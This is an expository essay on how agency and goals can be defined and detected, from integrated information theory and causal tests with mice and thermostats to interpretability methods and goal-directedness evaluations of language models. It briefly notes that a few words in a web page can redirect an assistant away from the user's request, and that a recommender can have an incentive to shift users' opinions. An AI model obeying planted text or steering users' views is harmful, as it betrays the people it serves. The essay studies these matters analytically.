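Φ comes from a disputed theory of consciousness, which makes it an awkward basis for a definition of agency. Barzegar and colleagues want to define agency without mentioning consciousness. *The Morphospace of Consciousness*, a survey of complexity measures, reports that other measures have proven more practical for autonomous processes. The group calculated the figures of 0.032 and 0.213 with the theory's third version, and Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) have since presented a fourth in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*.

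The Wisconsin group compares gates and elements to study autonomy, and doesn't claim that the animat is conscious. A sceptic about the theory can therefore accept Φ as a measure of how much a system's parts depend on one another, but then needs some other reason to choose it over its rivals. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, acknowledges that there is no generally accepted measure of autonomy and compares many candidates, including effective information. Some reflect only behaviour. For example, the information that an animat's sensors give about its motors is the same for any two animats that always respond identically. Others depend on the wiring, and she points out that different measures of a system's independence from its surroundings can give conflicting results.

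Animats are also tiny. Juel and colleagues chose them because a complete causal analysis is possible only in a very small network. That makes them suitable for testing a method, but they don't show what the method would find in a brain. Even 43 gates were too many for an exhaustive calculation. The group suggests that tracing causes backwards could help, since gates that many causes pass through are good places to look for larger units.

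The hardest result to accept is that two systems can do the same thing but be classified differently. The animats can differ in their moves, but Albantakis also describes a clearer case, a model of the network that controls cell division in fission yeast. The full network has a stable causal border throughout the cell cycle, while a functionally identical reduced network does not. Someone who thinks agency consists in what a system does will see this as evidence that Φ measures something else.

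Albantakis accepts that the verdicts differ and denies that this is a problem. In her view, whether a goal is meaningful to a system depends on what the system is, not on what it does. She adds that integration can be useful. In the hardest block-catching task, all eight animats that scored above 90% had feedback between their hidden elements, and the best animat without such feedback scored 89.8%. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) argue that integrated animats have an advantage because they fit more mechanisms into the same number of elements and connections.

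However, Albantakis also says that a one-way network could in principle solve any task, given enough elements and time. The advantage of integrated networks is therefore that they need fewer resources. This explains why evolution might favour integrated brains when resources are limited, but it isn't evidence that only integrated brains have goals. Two people could agree about all the one-way animat's connections and movements and still disagree about whether it is trying to catch the block.

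## A mouse on ice: a causal test for agents and its dependence on the choice of variables

One way to test whether a system is pursuing a goal is to change what its actions achieve and see whether it acts differently. Kenton and colleagues use this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slides to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. The chances of getting it are:

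heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

| Mouse ends up where it intended | Cheese is on the right | Success heading right | Success heading left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

If the experimenter swaps the odds of finding cheese on the left and right, a mouse that knows about the change switches from right to left. It also switches if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. This single choice is enough for the test, whereas such a small range of possible behaviours provides little evidence for the method of Orseau and colleagues to use.

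The mouse has to know about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese once without warning, the mouse will head right as usual even if it wants the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine putting the mouse on the ice many times, so it can learn from earlier trials.

### From experiments to a diagram

The test separates the two kinds of change with a device from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). Each ordinary variable gets a partner, called a mechanism variable, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes.

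| Ordinary variable | Mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| Which way the mouse heads | Its policy |
| Where it ends up | How often it slips |
| Whether it gets the cheese | How often the cheese is on the right |

Moving the cheese in one trial intervenes on an ordinary variable, while changing the odds for every trial intervenes on a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt to that change.

The first algorithm turns experiments into a diagram of arrows:

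1. Choose two of the six variables and hold the other four fixed.
2. Change one of the two and see whether the other responds. If it does for any setting of the other four, draw an arrow.
3. Repeat this for all 30 ordered pairs.
4. Check each arrow between two mechanisms to see whether it is "terminal", which means roughly that it points from something the system wants for its own sake.

For the mouse, the diagram has arrows from its heading to its position and from its position to the cheese. Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable. The slipperiness of the ice and the odds for the cheese also have arrows to the policy.

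Step 4 uses two checks to decide whether an arrow from an outcome's mechanism to a policy is terminal. The policy must still respond to the mechanism when the outcome has no further effects, and must stop responding when the action has no effects. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so the arrow passes the first check automatically. If a conveyor belt carried the mouse to the right whichever way it headed, the mouse would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved, so the arrow also passes the second check and is terminal.

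The arrow from the ice fails the first check because the mouse's position is only a means of getting cheese. If someone fed the mouse the same amount of cheese wherever it ended up, it would stop caring about the ice.

The second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to identify agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a goal if one starts from its mechanism. Decisions and goals connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent, and all other variables are chance variables. Here the heading is a decision, the cheese is its goal and the position is a chance variable.

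The same checks separate an intention from a side effect. When the woman reaches for her glass, her arm also casts a shadow on the table. She would still reach if her arm cast no shadow, but not if she knew that reaching wouldn't get her the glass. The test therefore distinguishes two outcomes that had the same status in the particle description.

A diagram of the ordinary variables can fail to show whether an effect is goal-directed or a side effect. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Earlier researchers had concluded that such a system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the model is built from past users' clicks, a change in how opinions respond to recommendations would change the model, and therefore the system's policy. The system's influence on opinions would then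 be goal-directed by this test. If the model comes from somewhere else, the influence may be a side effect, even though the ordinary variables and the arrows between them are the same in both cases.

### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms find the right diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always adopt a best policy after a change and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The proof also assumes that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. It therefore shows that the test finds the agents in a system that such a game describes correctly, but not that everything that adapts in this way is an agent.

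Real animals may break the rule about switching. Suppose a mouse keeps its direction when it gets cheese and changes direction when it doesn't. On the conveyor belt, it settles on one direction if the cheese is on the right and alternates if the cheese is on the left. Its behaviour still responds to the cheese although its choices have no effect, so the arrow fails the second check. The algorithm therefore detects no agent, even though this mouse would find the cheese and stay with it on a firm floor.

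### A thermostat and its designers

Suppose an engineer alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this test it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a thermostat that switched the heater on when the room was hot, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass the test when treated as one system.

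Kenton and colleagues say much the same about trained models whose policies no longer change. They consider it an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

Like a thermostat, a bacterium seems to fail the test on its own. Its response to food is largely fixed, so a cell with reversed signalling wouldn't correct itself, although its descendants might evolve a different response. The block-catching animats would also fail individually, since their wiring doesn't change during their lives, but would pass as evolving populations. This is true of both animats with perfect scores, the one with feedback and the one without, so the test, unlike Φ, doesn't distinguish between them.

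In an online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary of the paper, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A co-author answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. The co-author also hoped to define "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. An ant probably wouldn't be one, but a human would, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

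The test establishes only that natural selection responds to the consequences of a trait, which can happen without anything foreseeing them, so calling evolution a decision-maker goes too far. The result of the test also depends on history. A rock that fell into a pipe and an identical rock that a plumber chose to fit it behave the same way, but only the second belongs to a larger system that would have adapted to a wider pipe.

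The verdicts look less odd once a timescale is specified. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. They suggest measuring the speed of adaptation by changing mechanisms over different lengths of time. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes time part of the definition of agency for living things, whose working parts act, decay and regenerate at different rates. It distinguishes pursuing a goal, described as maintenance biased towards survival, from agency, in which the organism also anticipates and adjusts its interactions with its surroundings.

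### The same test on atoms

On the effect of choosing a coarser or finer description, Kenton and colleagues say only that it may affect whether the method finds agents. A stronger conclusion seems to follow for atoms. It is an inference from their definitions, not something they claim:

1. In a complete atomic model, each variable is the state of a particle at one moment, and its mechanism is the physical law that links this state to the moment before.
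2. Changing the law for one particle at one moment would not change the law for any other.
3. So there are no arrows between mechanisms.
4. The second algorithm identifies decisions and goals only from such arrows.
5. So it reports no agents, whatever the particles make up.

Their own discussion supports step 2. They describe physical laws as typical examples of mechanisms that don't respond to other mechanisms. The law relating temperature to altitude, for instance, is the same in every country. They also include a case with no agents, in which X causes Y, Y causes Z, and no mechanism responds to another.

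In the Game of Life, a programmer could run the experiment by changing the rule for one cell at one step. This may affect the later states of many cells, but it doesn't change their rules. A board that contains a chess player therefore has no agents by this test, nor would one that contained a learning mouse.

Nobody can change the laws of physics for a single particle. Kenton and colleagues require a clear way to intervene on every variable, including the mechanisms, so the test may have no result for real atoms, rather than a negative one. A reader of their summary objected more generally that a mechanism is only the modeller's invention if nobody can intervene on it and it can be detected only through the variable it governs.

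An appendix to the paper shows that the size of the parts doesn't determine whether something counts as an agent. Without it, the inference would seem to favour Hoel, since a person would be an agent in a psychological model and not in an atomic one.

### Learning over three days

The appendix describes a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options such as slot machines and receives a reward each time. In a diagram of two rounds, the choice and reward in the first round affect the policy in the second. Kenton and colleagues then simplify the diagram by leaving out the first round's choice and reward, so that the first round's reward odds affect the second policy directly. They also merge the two rounds' odds into one variable and the two policies into another. In the merged diagram the policy responds to the odds, and the algorithm for detecting agents finds a decision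 with the reward as its goal.

A simple mouse shows where the agent comes from. There is no ice, and the cheese stays in one place for three days. The mouse goes left on the first day and right on the second. On the third it follows this rule:

left, if it found cheese on the first day only; otherwise right

If a model includes what the mouse found on each day, the rule for the third day is a fixed mechanism. Moving the cheese changes what the mouse finds and where it goes, but not the rule, so the algorithm detects no agent.

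A second model leaves out the mouse's behaviour on the first two days and treats the cheese's position on all three days as one variable. In this model, moving the cheese from right to left changes the mouse's choice on the third day from right to left. If the mouse got cheese every day whatever it did, or never got any, it would always go right on the third day, so it also passes the check that the habit-driven mouse failed. The algorithm now finds an agent that wants cheese, although the mouse behaves the same way in both models.

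This example does not involve atoms. The detailed model has no agent because it includes the mouse's memory, so a fixed rule can account for each choice. A complete model of neurons with fixed rules for learning would have no agent either.

Conversely, an agent can appear in a model with atomic detail, provided that the model leaves out how the mouse learned. Suppose we describe the mouse's body on the third day atom by atom, but leave out the first two days. The arrangement of its atoms depends on where the cheese has been, and determines whether the mouse gets it, so the algorithm would label this arrangement a decision. Kenton and colleagues point out that when a model omits the real decision, the algorithm labels the effects of that decision as decisions instead.

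*Agency in Physics* (2020) makes a similar point about agency in general, which it attributes to describing events in a way that ignores some of the physical links between them. A physicist who says that a gas heats up if we compress it leaves out whatever made us compress it. But ignoring causes isn't enough to produce an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense. We also ignore the causes of a coin toss, but its result is a chance variable because the coin doesn't land differently when someone changes the stakes.

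When a reader asked how much computation the method would need, one of the authors suggested coarse-graining the variables. The author expected this to preserve the presence of agency, but not the number of agents or the choice of decisions and goals, and had no results on it at the time. The three-day mouse is a counterexample if merging days counts as coarse-graining. The expectation could still be right for models whose mechanisms already sum up many trials, which may be the models the author had in mind.

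### Two agents or one

The best evidence that the number of agents can change is a system from machine learning with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The actor's goal is a high prediction for the action it takes. The critic's goal is accuracy, which it scores as:

−(reward − prediction)²

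Suppose action 1 earns a reward of 3 and action 2 earns 5. The critic predicts 3 and 5, and the actor chooses action 2. If the experimenter swaps the rewards, the critic learns to predict 5 and 3, and the actor changes to action 1. But if the experimenter also holds the critic's predictions at 3 and 5, the actor keeps choosing action 2, and the critic's score falls from 0 to −4. The algorithm finds two agents with different goals because the actor responds to the critic's predictions and the critic responds to the rewards.

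A coarser diagram leaves out the critic and has only one agent, which chooses actions to get reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate.

In the finer diagram, the actor's goal is high predictions and the critic's goal is correct ones. Neither agent has reward as its goal, but together they pursue it. Kenton and colleagues say that describing the two agents' joint influence would require a new concept, whereas the coarser diagram shows it directly. This is a better example of what a coarse description adds than a higher score in bits, because it concerns the goal itself. The finer model still isn't missing anything, since someone who swapped the rewards and let both parts adapt would see the system as a whole follow the reward.

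A third diagram includes the critic as an agent but wrongly treats the actor's choice as chance, and it implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had raised this seemingly reasonable diagram as a reason to doubt such analyses. The test rules it out because the actor's policy responds to the critic's, so a modeller who includes both can't treat the actor as chance.

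### How a model without agents can become a model with them

The general version of this puzzle is how parts that are not agents can make up an agent. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls it the reductive agency problem. In his terms, an agent's action depends on a model of the action's consequences. The variables in an ordinary causal diagram respond only to other variables, and adding arrows doesn't produce a variable that responds to such a model.

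The difference between an agent and a machine that behaves the same way appears only under intervention. For example, an investor can put in up to a dollar and receives a payout that depends on the amount. If someone fixes the payout in advance, an investor who understands this stops investing because the amount no longer affects the payout, whereas a machine that was set to invest the same amount keeps investing.

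Wentworth proposes abstraction as the answer. A finer model without agents abstracts into a coarser one with agents if we can answer some questions about the finer model, including questions about interventions, by translating them into questions about the coarser one.

One of his examples behaves partly like an agent. Suppose five thermometers hang in the same room, and a warning light comes on if one of them disagrees with the rest. Left alone, they all read about 20°C and the light stays off. If someone warms one of them by hand, the light comes on. The circuit contains only ordinary causes, but at a coarser level we can say that the light responds to a change in the causal structure, because one thermometer no longer depends on the room's temperature. The circuit still isn't an agent, because it doesn't choose anything based on what the choice would lead to.

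In the three-day mouse example, "What would the mouse do if the cheese were on the left?" is a question about the coarse model. The corresponding question in the fine model is what the mouse would do if the cheese were on the left on all three days, and both models give the same answer. Here a model without agents does abstract into a model with one, but the example doesn't provide the general theory Wentworth wants of which models abstract into which, and which questions carry over from one to the other.

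Simplifying a causal model can also reveal an agent's policy. *Do Not Marginalize Mechanisms, Rather Consolidate!* (2023) starts from a complicated causal diagram of a platform-game character who can collect a coin, pick up a power-up, fight an enemy and reach a flag. The method combines the equations while keeping the effects of chosen interventions, here forbidding the character to target the coin or the enemy. The combined equation shows that the character takes the coin, unless forbidden, and then heads for the flag. The character skips the power-up, which is worth little alone, although the power-up and the enemy together would earn more. The full equations already contained this policy, but it was hard to see. They also included variables for targets and planned actions, so the example shows how to make an agent's policy clearer, not how to get an agent from parts that have no aims.

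### Does this make agency subjective?

Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on the describer's choices, and cite as support the dependence of Kenton and colleagues' test on the choice of variables. They call the full set of choices a reference frame. A frame specifies the system's boundary and goals, whether the system is the source of its actions, and what counts as adapting. For example, the boundary around a person holding a stick can include or exclude the stick. A fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires the same input to produce different outputs at different times. The bacterium's response to food is adaptive only in the first sense.

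The variables alone can change which things are decisions and goals. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, three people model the making of a thermometer:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

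These answers are consistent because each model covers part of what happened. A designer chose a blueprint to get a thermometer that would read correctly. In the second model, calling the thermometer a decision means only that someone decided to make it that way.

Something can be relative to a frame without being subjective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. We choose the frame, but both speeds are matters of fact, and anyone can convert one into the other.

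The comparison with agency is only partly successful. Someone with the first thermometer model can work out what the other two modellers will find, and someone with the full model of the three-day mouse can predict what the merged model will show. But the conversion goes only one way, because the smaller models have lost information. Abel and colleagues haven't yet given a precise definition of a frame or rules for converting between frames. They describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

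Their conclusion that the choice is arbitrary is a further claim, and some choices are clearly worse than others for a given purpose. We can't tell what the mouse wants from a model that leaves out the cheese, or explain the actor's choices with one that leaves out its goal. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn when the grass needs it. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, because the model omits what he can still do, such as walk around the garden.

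Once someone has chosen the variables and a way to change each of them, experiments determine whether a policy adapts. A new description of the rock that fell into the pipe doesn't make it adapt, unless the description adds someone who would have removed the rock or chosen a different one. To this extent, the presence of an agent is as objective as any other result about causes.

The division between ordinary variables and mechanisms leaves more room for choice. In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary, one author agreed that the method relies on this division and pointed to the repeated game, where what happens in a single round is an ordinary variable and what stays the same across rounds is a mechanism. That works for a mouse that returns to the ice every day, but less well for a person who faces a choice once, or who changes a lifelong policy after hearing one piece of news.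 A reader raised the second case, and the diagrams don't allow a single event to alter a mechanism directly.

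## A language model: the level at which intentions could be attributed

A single piece of new information can change what a language model does next, much as it can for a person. A language model is a neural network, which is a very large calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a text and gives each possible next word a probability. A program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train some models further to answer as an assistant, and let them operate tools such as a web browser through some of the words they produce. Developers call the result an AI agent, whether or not it has goals of its own.

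Suppose a user asks an assistant to book the cheapest train to Leeds. The assistant tries one website, finds it is down, tries another and buys a ticket for £23. Saying that it intended to get a cheap ticket seems natural, but "it" could refer to several things.

| Level | What a state consists of | Where a goal might be |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons | The positions and motions of charges in the chips | No obvious place |
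| Bits | Which memory cells and wires hold 0 and which hold 1 | The stored text of the request |
| Activations | The numbers the network calculates from the text on the way to its output | A pattern that steers the output towards one result |
| Policy | The probability of each next word after every possible text | A tendency to reach the same result from many texts |
| Character | What the assistant in the conversation says and does | What the assistant claims to want and keeps working towards |
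| Group of copies | The texts of several runs and the messages between them | A result that the runs work towards together |
| Training process | The weights as they change, and the rewards that change them | The results that earn reward |

The electrons in the hardware determine the bits, which determine the network's activations, and these determine the probability of each possible next word. Intentions could be attributed to the character the model writes, which depends on the text as well as the network, because the same network can write the lines of a helpful assistant or a swindler in a story. They could also be attributed to a group of several runs, or to the training process, which took place before the conversation began.

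These levels needn't have the same goal. The character is looking for a cheap ticket, while the training process may have rewarded replies that people rated highly. The policy could be aimed at either goal, just as the woman reaching for the glass could have wanted to drink from it or to clear the table. The two goals might lead to different replies only if the user had no way to find out what other tickets cost.

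### Why bits are reliable

Engineers build chips so that bits behave predictably even though electrons don't. Suppose a chip uses 0 volts for 0 and 1 volt for 1, its circuits treat anything below half a volt as 0, and the random motion of electrons typically shifts a voltage by 0.02 volts at each step. If these errors added up, the typical error after 10,000 steps would be:

0.02 × √10,000 = 2 volts

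This is twice the difference between a 0 and a 1, so the signal would be lost. But each logic gate outputs a voltage close to 0 or 1 even if its input is slightly off. Errors therefore don't accumulate, and a bit flips only if a single disturbance exceeds half a volt, which is 25 times the typical size.

All the voltages that count as 1 also have the same effect on later bits. Measuring the voltages more precisely wouldn't help someone who knows the bits predict the next ones, except in the very rare cases where a bit flips. Eberhardt and Lee's complaint about macrostates whose members have different effects therefore doesn't apply to bits. The grouping isn't only the describer's choice, because the gates respond in the same way to 0.9 volts and 1.1 volts, just as the bacterium's receptors respond alike to many arrangements of food molecules.

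Hoel uses computers as an example of a system with several useful scales, including the circuits, the machine code and the operating system. He points out that most ways to group a system's parts are useless, such as grouping a computer's logic gates at random. Bits are a useful level of description because of how the gates work, and any higher level needs a similar kind of fact to make it useful.

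### Could goals be reliable too?

Training might have made goals work somewhat like bits in a language model's activations, even though nobody designed them to. If so, many different activation patterns would count as the same goal and have the same effect on what the assistant eventually achieves, and something would correct small departures from that goal.

The computer usually chooses words using a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates random-looking numbers from a stored number called a seed. Given a description of the bits that includes the seed, the next word is almost certain. The policy omits the seed, as the modeller of the eight-state chain omitted the dial. Much of the randomness at the policy level, which looks like noise that a goal would have to persist despite, therefore comes from what the description leaves out.

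The assistant's request stays in the text, which gives it a way to correct itself. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that it drifts away from the task. The chance that it is still on course after 100 steps is:

0.99^100 = 37%

If it rereads the request after each step and corrects 95% of its lapses, the chance of an uncorrected lapse falls to 0.05% per step:

0.9995^100 = 95%

This keeps the goal stable, roughly as logic gates restore a voltage that has drifted. The assistant did something similar when the first website failed and it tried a second one in pursuit of the same goal.

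But a gate restores any bit, whatever program is running, while an assistant may keep to one goal and lose another. A few words in a web page can also replace the user's request with a different one. By Flint's standard, being so easy to redirect is not evidence against a goal, but it does mean that the goal may lie more in the text than in the network. Only experiments on a particular assistant can show how well it keeps to a goal, and against which disturbances.

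### Swapping values inside a network

Researchers often use causal abstraction to try to show that a network contains a particular variable, whether or not that variable is a goal. A coarser causal model is an abstraction of a finer one if we can translate the fine states into coarse ones in a way that meets two conditions. Intervening on the fine model and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding intervention on the coarse model, and every coarse state must correspond to at least one fine state.

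Here the fine model is the network, and the coarse model is an algorithm that someone thinks the network follows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of items. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and then compares the two results.

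To test whether a network works this way, we can use an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's state from one run into another:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as A, A, B, C. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a second input, such as A, B, C, C. The left pair doesn't match and the right pair does, so the answer is again "no".
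3. Choose the part of the network that supposedly stores whether the left pair matches. Copy its value from the second run into the first.
4. Let the first run continue, and compare its answer with the one the algorithm gives after the same swap.

| | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | Yes | No | No |
| Second input | No | Yes | No |
| Base input after the swap | No | No | Yes |

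Neither input gives "yes" by itself, so a "yes" after the swap is good evidence that the chosen part stores what we thought. If it had stored only the first item, the swap would have replaced an A with an A and the answer would have stayed "no". Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

The chosen part can be a combination of activations rather than a group of neurons. Suppose the sum of two neurons' activations stores whether the left pair matches, and their difference stores something else. The activations are 3 and 1 in the base run and 1 and 1 in the second run. To swap only the sum, we change it from 4 to 2 and keep the difference at 2, which gives activations of 2 and 0, a pair that occurred in neither run.

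Taking sums and differences is an example of a linear map, which multiplies activations by fixed numbers and adds the results. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a method in which a computer searches for a linear map that makes the network's answers after swaps agree with the algorithm's. However, the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, including complicated nonlinear ones.

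### When any network matches any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that this freedom makes the definition almost empty. If the network gives the right answers and meets four other conditions, some map will match it to any algorithm for the same task. The other conditions are that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
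- every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible answer
- the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Such a map can exist because different inputs leave different activations. The map can in effect identify the input from the activations and compute what the algorithm would have stored. After a swap, it can select activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to supply enough distinct states. The code book that turned random cells in the Game of Life into a brilliant chess game had the same fault.

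The proof shows only that a map exists, so the experiments also matter. In the task with four items, Sutter and colleagues used a small network with three layers of 16 neurons. Linear maps matched it well to the obvious algorithm in the early layers but much less well in the third, which would suggest that the information was harder to use there. With a more powerful non-linear map, the difference between layers disappeared. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% agreement on untrained networks with random weights.

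The language models came from the Pythia family and had between 31 million and 410 million weights. They had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores the order in which the names occur and uses it to choose between them. Only the two larger sizes learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% agreement on untrained models of every size.

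The largest model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers gave near-perfect agreement throughout the model's training, even before the model had learned anything. The agreement of linear maps, however, rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

Not every attempted match worked. In the task with four items, one algorithm copies the first item and does everything else in a single step, and its agreement stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map wasn't powerful enough, because further experiments suggested the network did keep the identity of the first item. So a failure to find a match can also be due to the map.

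### Claims to have found a goal

Suppose researchers claim to have found where an assistant stores its aim, which is either "get the cheapest ticket" or "get the fastest ticket". When they copy the supposed aim from one conversation into another, the assistant switches from the £23 slow train to the £60 express. This would be weak evidence for their claim if they had used an unrestricted map to locate the aim, because the map itself might have produced the switch.

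Sutter and colleagues discuss several ways to restrict the map, and each has a drawback. One is to allow only linear maps, which is reasonable if networks store information linearly, but some evidence suggests they don't always. Linear maps also sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the model itself gave the right answer, so even a linear map may produce some of the agreement itself.

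Another approach is to weigh the agreement against the complexity of the map. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, small networks trained to read information out of a larger one. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise and how long a description it needed, but never settled on how much complexity to allow.

Researchers can also test whether the map still works in new cases. Agreement was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to train the map. Trying new cases seems the most useful test for a supposed goal, because a goal is meant to explain behaviour in situations nobody has examined yet. If researchers find a map using train tickets, copying the aim of speed into a conversation about parcels should make the assistant choose faster delivery. They should also show that the same procedure fails on an untrained network.

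Passing these tests would show that the network contains a variable with the right effects, but that variable might not be a goal. A setting that makes the assistant answer in French could pass all of them. For the variable to be a goal, the matching algorithm would also need a step that compares possible actions by their results, as the chess machine did when it lowered the score of any move that would lose the queen. The swap should change which results the assistant ranks highest, and the assistant should then work out how to achieve them.

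### Testing intentions from outside

Other researchers change what the model's actions achieve, without looking inside the network. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention roughly as follows: an agent acts in order to bring about an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good had that outcome been guaranteed.

Suppose a ticket is worth 10 to the assistant and the effort of searching subtracts 1. Searching is then worth 9 and doing nothing is worth 0. If a ticket were going to arrive anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, so the assistant would not search. It therefore searches in order to get a ticket. The search also adds one to the website's visitor count. If the count were going to rise anyway, searching would still be worth 9 and doing nothing 0, so the rise is a side effect.

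Ward and colleagues use the definition to infer the intentions of language models and simpler learning systems from their behaviour. An experimenter can put the guarantee in the model's prompt, for example by adding that a colleague has already bought the ticket. This is much easier than giving one to a mouse. But the model might not treat the sentence as true, or it might stop searching because such sentences usually come before a change of subject. Varying the wording and the kind of guarantee would help distinguish these explanations.

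Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal that someone has given it. They measure its skills on separate subtasks, predict how well it could do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compare the prediction with what it does. In simplified form:

goal-directedness = (actual score − score from random choices) / (predicted score − score from random choices)

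Suppose random choices score 0. One model has the skills to score 80 but scores 60, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A weaker model has the skills to score 40 and scores 38, so its goal-directedness is 0.95. The measure therefore separates trying from ability, which a test score alone can't do.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required them to gather information, think through a problem and carry out a plan. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts made only a moderate difference. Several generations of models have come out since, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

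A low score doesn't show why a model fell short. The model may have pursued something else, given up early, or found it harder to combine its skills than to use them one at a time. A high score shows that the model works towards the goal in its instructions, but doesn't show that it has any goal without them.

### A fixed policy and a new instruction

According to Kenton and colleagues, a trained policy, like the thermostat, generally fails their test by itself, although the training process passes. They were considering systems that learn from rewards, most of which would adopt a new policy only after retraining in a new environment.

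Language models are a harder case. Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies people as agents, and that people are easy to inform of a change because we can tell them in ordinary language. We can inform a language model in the same way. If the buttons on a website have swapped functions and a sentence in the text explains this, a capable assistant will press the other button, even though its weights have not changed.

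Whether this counts as adapting depends on what we call the policy. If the policy is the complete rule that gives the probability of each word after every possible text, it hasn't changed, because it already covered texts containing that sentence, but if it is how the assistant uses the buttons during this conversation, it has. We could also describe the three-day mouse in both ways.

The same argument would apply to a person if someone could write down how their brain responds to every possible sequence of experiences. So fixed weights don't by themselves show that a system has no intentions, though they do limit how it can adapt. An assistant that learns about the buttons in one conversation will press the wrong one in the next, unless the new text includes that information or the assistant can consult earlier notes.

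### Does the computer have the right causal structure?

Integrated information theory gives a different reason to deny that a language model has goals of its own. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a small network of simple units and to a basic computer that simulates it. The two are functionally equivalent, but the theory's results for them differ because it considers how the computer's physical parts affect one another, whatever program it runs. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate a person's behaviour without having the person's experience.

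Their paper is about consciousness, so to apply it to goals we have to add Albantakis's premise that only a system with its own causal border can have intrinsic goals. We would then look for an agent at the level of the hardware. The language model, its character and its policy would be patterns that an observer finds in the hardware's behaviour.

If this is right, the same model could have goals of its own on one kind of chip and none on another, even if it produced the same words on both. People who accept the theory expect this, but it means the claim cannot be tested by observing the model's behaviour. The argument also does not apply to extrinsic goals, so it gives no reason to stop predicting an assistant's behaviour from what it is trying to achieve.

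### Does agency require valuing?

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, also thinks the hardware matters, for a reason that has to do with noise. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A digital computer works only if its code filters out the small fluctuations in its parts. Large fluctuations would destroy whatever it is simulating.
2. In a living thing, behaviour at large scales grows out of fluctuations at smaller ones. The physical process and the thinking are inseparable, so the "software" dies with the body.
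3. Storing knowledge is easy, because any lasting trace can carry information if something can decode it.
4. A desire has to produce action from within, and a stored code can't do this by itself.
5. So a digital system can have something like knowledge but not desires or values, and without them it isn't an agent in the full sense.

For Kiefer, an agent is something that originates a change. Someone who clears a pipe with a chemical cleaner doesn't become a corrosive agent, because the cleaner does the corroding. On this view, an assistant that books a ticket might have the same relation to the people who built and instructed it as the cleaner has to the person who pours it.

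Kiefer admits that this definition seems to cover every physical system, including computers, since the parts of all such systems fluctuate by themselves. In response, Kiefer suggests that no coherent agent exists at the scale at which people credit AI systems with intelligence. The electrons in the chip have activity of their own, but the code prevents that activity from shaping the words the model produces.

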